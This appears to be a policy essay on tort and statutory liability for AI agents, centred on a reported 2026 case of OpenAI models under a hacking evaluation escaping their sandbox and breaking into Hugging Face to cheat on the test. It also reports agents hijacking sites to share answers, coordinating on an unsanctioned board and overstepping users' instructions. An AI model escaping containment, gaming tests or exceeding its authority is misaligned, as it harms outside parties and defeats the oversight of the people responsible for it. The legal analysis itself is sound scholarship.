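In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills when the models escaped from their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did it to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and run it, so no other company in the chain could share the blame. That leaves only the question of whether a company should pay for harm its agents cause even if it was careful.

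According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had taken part in the intrusion. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents had carried it out, and that more than 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in which Claude hacked outside systems during security exercises, and that Google has confirmed similar behavior by Gemini.

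OpenAI may not have been careful. It called the incident "unprecedented", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), but outside researchers later found that its agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. If OpenAI knew about the hijackings by July, a court could easily find that it should have expected another escape. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, so its claim may never reach a court. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents, so a public case is still possible.

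### Why hacking law and negligence may leave the loss uncompensated

According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking statute, would probably have applied if a person had done what the agents did. But the Act's central offense is *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorization, and no individual at OpenAI directed the break-in. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats the company's liability under the Act as an open question. Victims can also sue for compensation under the Act, but they must prove a violation of the same provisions, and the Act expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software.

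The law sometimes holds one person responsible for what another person or an animal did. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, an online essay, explains why two such rules don't help here. Someone who orders a dog to attack counts as the attacker only because they intended the attack. Vicarious liability doesn't depend on the employer's intent, so OpenAI would have been liable if an employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test. The essay credits Gabriel Weil with the point that a nightclub is liable for a rough bouncer, but a model is neither a person nor an employee. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes that would hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

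Negligence doesn't require intent, but Hugging Face might be unable to prove that OpenAI was careless. It would have to show how a careful laboratory would have contained the models, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. A court could instead infer carelessness from the event itself. Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the vehicle's software. The same inference seems reasonable for a break-in by models under test.

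However, OpenAI could rebut the inference by proving that it took every reasonable precaution. If it succeeded, Hugging Face would bear a loss it had done nothing to cause. Hawthorne suggests in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong framework for agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. Even a claimant who can prove carelessness may recover little, because much of what a hacked company loses is purely financial.

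### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil bases his case for strict liability on *externalities*, which are harms to people outside a transaction. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he argued that advanced AI can injure people who neither made nor bought it, so its price doesn't reflect the risk to them. Making the responsible company pay for that harm gives it a reason to weigh the risk properly.

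US law already imposes strict liability for *abnormally dangerous* activities. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, such an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. More than a billion people use AI, which favors developers on the second requirement, but a court could treat training the most capable models as the relevant activity, and very few companies do that. The Hugging Face intrusion apparently caused no physical harm, so this rule would probably not have covered it unless a legislature had extended it.

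Strict liability can also affect how much risky work a developer does and whether it looks for safer methods. Suppose a developer runs 200 security tests a year. Each is worth $50,000 to the developer and requires $10,000 of reasonable precautions. Even with those precautions, each test has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing outsiders a $60 million loss, so the expected loss is $60,000 per test. The developer could halve this risk by spending $1 million a year on research into better isolation.

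| Rule and response | Developer's yearly gain | Outsiders' uncompensated loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence: takes the reasonable precautions, does no research | $8 million | $12 million | −$4 million |
| Strict liability: stops testing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability: does the research and keeps testing | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |

Under a negligence rule, the developer owes nothing because it has taken reasonable care, so it keeps running the tests even though they do more harm than good. It also has no financial reason to fund the research unless a court would find it careless not to, which is hard to prove when nobody has invented the method yet. Under strict liability, the research saves the developer $6 million a year in expected compensation and makes the tests worth running.

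A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes a narrower rule: courts would treat an AI's actions as those of the company deploying it, and would ask whether the AI had intent wherever the law requires intent. Courts would then treat OpenAI as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself. This would fill the gap in hacking law without making companies pay for accidents that a careful person would not have to pay for. But a court would have to decide whether a model intended something, and the rule is harder to apply when more companies are involved. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, both Anysphere and PocketOS could plausibly count as the company deploying the agent.

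### The case for negligence

A negligence rule gives companies a clear reward for being careful, because those that take the required precautions owe nothing. Its defenders also think it unfair to make a company pay for losses it could not reasonably have avoided. But the injured person could not have avoided them either, and got none of the profit. The economic arguments for negligence seem more persuasive than the one about fairness.

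A developer doesn't receive all the benefits of its work. Suppose each test in the example also gives outsiders $30,000 of benefit, because the developer publishes security flaws that other companies then fix. The original tests would produce a net gain of $2 million a year for society. If the research into better isolation failed, the developer would still stop testing under strict liability, because it would pay for all the harm and receive none of the outside benefit. A negligence rule would let the tests continue.

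Strict liability is also less effective when a developer cannot pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a laboratory has only $30 million, and a $20,000 precaution would halve the 1-in-1,000 chance of the $60 million loss. The precaution reduces the expected harm by $30,000, so the laboratory ought to take it. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the laboratory only $15,000 in expected payments, because the laboratory can't pay more than $30 million. Under negligence, the precaution frees the laboratory from liability and saves it $30,000. Negligence loses this advantage if the court can't work out which precautions were reasonable.

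Weil has proposed punitive damages to address harms too large for any company to pay for. When an agent causes a modest loss through a failure that could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay extra to reflect the larger risk. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind. But US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful company would not owe them without a change in the law.

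### Ramakrishnan's revised negligence rule

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for holding developers of general-purpose models liable. It argues that negligence is more flexible than the alternatives and takes better account of the benefits that risky work brings to others.

Ramakrishnan finds product liability too narrow because it fits badly when a company stores a model, gives it away, provides private access to it or uses it internally. The Hugging Face intrusion involved internal use. OpenAI had not sold the agents doing the test to anyone, and the mistake may have been in how it ran the test, which is a procedure rather than a product. Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability is designed around consumers' interests, and Hugging Face was a third party with no role in the test.

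One of the article's criticisms of vicarious liability is what it calls the "baseline problem". A court can't find an AI negligent without a standard to compare it with. A careful human is an odd standard for software that can find security flaws much faster than most experts but may misjudge what it is allowed to do. Comparing it with other AI systems would excuse any fault they all share.

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. Developers would owe a duty of care covering economic and emotional injury when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Courts would also adopt a *malfunction doctrine*, which would let a claimant take a case to the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behavior resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety.

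Hugging Face would benefit from both changes, since hacking is a crime when a person does it. The PocketOS deletion is a less clear case. It plainly violated what a customer could expect, so PocketOS could probably use the malfunction doctrine. The car rental businesses would also need the wider duty, because their loss was financial. But an employee who deletes a database by mistake is careless, not obviously a serious wrongdoer.

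Neither change would make a careful company pay. The malfunction doctrine makes it easier to get a case before a jury, but the jury could still find that the developer took reasonable care. That seems a sensible compromise if most agent failures involve some carelessness that is hard to prove. It is less satisfactory if many failures are unavoidable, and nobody has good figures on how many are.

Ramakrishnan also warns that any liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, and concludes that regulation that applies before harm occurs is urgently needed. OpenAI did not disclose the May incidents until outsiders had found them. This is consistent with Ramakrishnan's concern, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. Strict liability might reduce the problem a little, because a developer would owe compensation whether or not it knew of the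 risk, but the developer would still have a reason to avoid creating records that link its model to the harm.

### The Reasonable Agent standard

Any negligence rule needs a definition of reasonable care, and *Acting with AI* proposes one for the developers of agents. Its "Reasonable Agent" standard has four parts:

- *constraint verification*, or checking a planned action against the limits the user set
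- *epistemic transparency*, or making clear what the agent knows and what it is only guessing
- *runtime grounding*, or confirming with the user before the agent changes course
- *forensic logging*, or keeping a record that investigators can use later

Despite the name, the standard describes what the developer must build, so a court wouldn't have to judge the agent as if it were a person.

One of the paper's cases illustrates the standard. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman told the organizers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. An agent that met the standard would have compared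 the sponsorship with his instructions and waited for him to wake up before committing his money.

The standard gives courts something concrete to check, but it would not prevent every failure. Zhang and colleagues found that agents sometimes overstep even after consulting the user. If the developer had built in all four safeguards and an agent still overstepped, a claim based only on negligence would probably fail.

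Besides negligence, *Acting with AI* draws on employers' liability and strict product liability to cover what it calls autonomous drift, in which an agent changes its own goals or takes unvetted actions without confirmation. The Hugging Face intrusion seems to fit that category. But both doctrines are hard to apply to it, as described earlier, because OpenAI's models were neither its employees nor, in this test, a product it had sold.

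### Three US proposals

The AI LEAD Act would make developers strictly liable for some harm, but only if the claimant proves a defect. Three newer US proposals address unintended harm by AI agents, but only two would make a company that took reasonable care pay.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, it would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. An agent's operators would be liable only if they knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both developers and operators.

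The bill is therefore stricter with developers than with deployers. In the Singapore hypothetical, Alice only wanted to book a class and did not know that her agent would hack a cloud company, so she would probably not be liable. OpenAI would struggle to deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, since it was testing for that. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, which makes this a negligence rule with criminal penalties. Murphy says that executives could go to prison. Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness, so I expect that part to attract particularly strong opposition.

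Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would go further and make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. If the final text matches these descriptions, Hugging Face would have a claim without having to prove that OpenAI was careless. Stanciuc mentions no liability for deployers under the draft, so deployers would presumably remain liable under ordinary law.

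The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for US states, separate from the Institute's product liability bill. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, and makes their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The claimant doesn't have to prove a defect, and a developer can't argue in its defense that the model acted on its own. California's AB 316 also bars that defense.

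| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft | AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | Federal | Federal | State |
| Who is liable | Developers and operators | Developers | Developers of frontier models |
| For what | Hacking | Harm caused by their agents | Catastrophic harm only |
| Standard | Developers: lack of reasonable safeguards, plus actual or expected knowledge that the agent could hack | Liable despite reasonable care | Strict liability, with no need to prove a defect |
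| Deployers | Liable if they knew the agent would recklessly cause harm by hacking | Apparently left to ordinary law | Exempt from the bill, but not from other law |
| Would it cover Hugging Face? | Only if OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable | Probably | Probably not |
| Latest reported status | Announced October 1, 2026 | Discussion draft released October 7, 2026 | Model bill for states to adopt |

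Accounts differ on whether the first bill has been introduced. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" it, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) calls it upcoming, but Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that they had introduced it. If they had, it faces the same January 2027 deadline as the AI LEAD Act. Trahan's proposal is at an earlier stage. It is a discussion draft, which lawmakers use to collect comments before introducing a bill.

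### What counts as a catastrophe

The Institute's bill would not cover most failures in which an agent acts outside its role, because it covers only catastrophic harm. That means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The manufacturer that lost $2 million when an agent canceled its freight would get nothing under the bill, even if the developer had clearly contributed to the loss.

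Deaths and injuries over 12 months, across all of one developer's models, can be added together to reach the bill's threshold. If a developer's models caused 60 deaths in March and 40 in November, the families of those killed in March could use the bill only after the November deaths. Until then, they would have to wait or prove negligence or a defect. Lawmakers might do better to base the threshold on the kind of risk the developer created, as the common law does for dynamite, than on how many people happened to die.

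Where the bill applies, it protects deployers more than any other proposal here. Suppose a power company gives an agent far more access than it needs, and the agent shuts down part of the grid. Under the bill, the developer would owe compensation for all the resulting harm, while the power company and the application builder would owe nothing unless they were affiliated with the developer. But the power company's own customers could still sue it for negligence. The developer could seek contribution from other frontier developers under the bill, but it could recover from the power company only under ordinary state law, because the bill voids any promise by a developer's customer to indemnify the developer.

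This is hard to justify as a way of preventing accidents, because the power company could have limited the agent's access cheaply. The Institute's reason is that no deployer could absorb or insure against a loss of that size. That is a good reason to make the developer pay the injured people, but a weaker reason to leave the developer's claim against a careless power company to ordinary state law.

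The bill also makes developers of open-weight models strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability doesn't cover agents with no owner. The five-year rule would let people harmed by such an agent sue the frontier developer whose published weights it ran on, if the harm was large enough. For smaller losses, they would still have no obvious defendant.

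### The Trump administration's position

The White House has said that liability should discipline AI developers, but it has not proposed any of these changes. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to remedy any harm.

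An earlier White House framework was more protective of developers. According to The Fulcrum, it opposed holding them responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. The two positions are compatible if "misuse" means what a person deliberately does with a model. A developer could then be liable for the Hugging Face intrusion but not for a customer's fraud.

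The distinction is harder to apply when a user's instructions contribute to the problem but aren't clearly wrong. In the Australian gym case, according to one account, Andrew asked to move up the waiting list before the agent removed a stranger from it. The developer could call that misuse, but Andrew could say that he never asked the agent to remove anyone. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who says it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to any harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

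Existing law also has gaps. If Weil is right about hacking law, the Justice Department may have no crime to prosecute when nobody intended a break-in. The demand for immediate disclosure also appears to go beyond state law. *Media Monitor* says that AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports only of the most serious incidents, such as those causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion.

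### Critics of expanded liability

Roll Call describes Hawley's support for new AI regulation as out of step with much of the Republican Party. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The law fellow Kevin Frazier objects more specifically to state liability rules. According to Weil's summary in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Frazier thinks that differing state rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that norms for AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law.

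The concern about differing state rules applies to the Institute's bill, since each state could adopt its own version, but not to the two federal proposals if they set one national rule. The concern about small developers is weaker against the Institute's bill, because it covers only companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, a threshold few small firms will reach. It could matter more for the CLAIM Act if the act has no similar limit, because a small developer could then owe compensation for an accident it could not reasonably have prevented.

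Frazier's point about unsettled norms is a better argument against negligence than against strict liability. If nobody yet knows what reasonable care looks like for an agent, a court will struggle to decide whether a developer took it. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide that, although it still has to decide whether the agent caused the harm.
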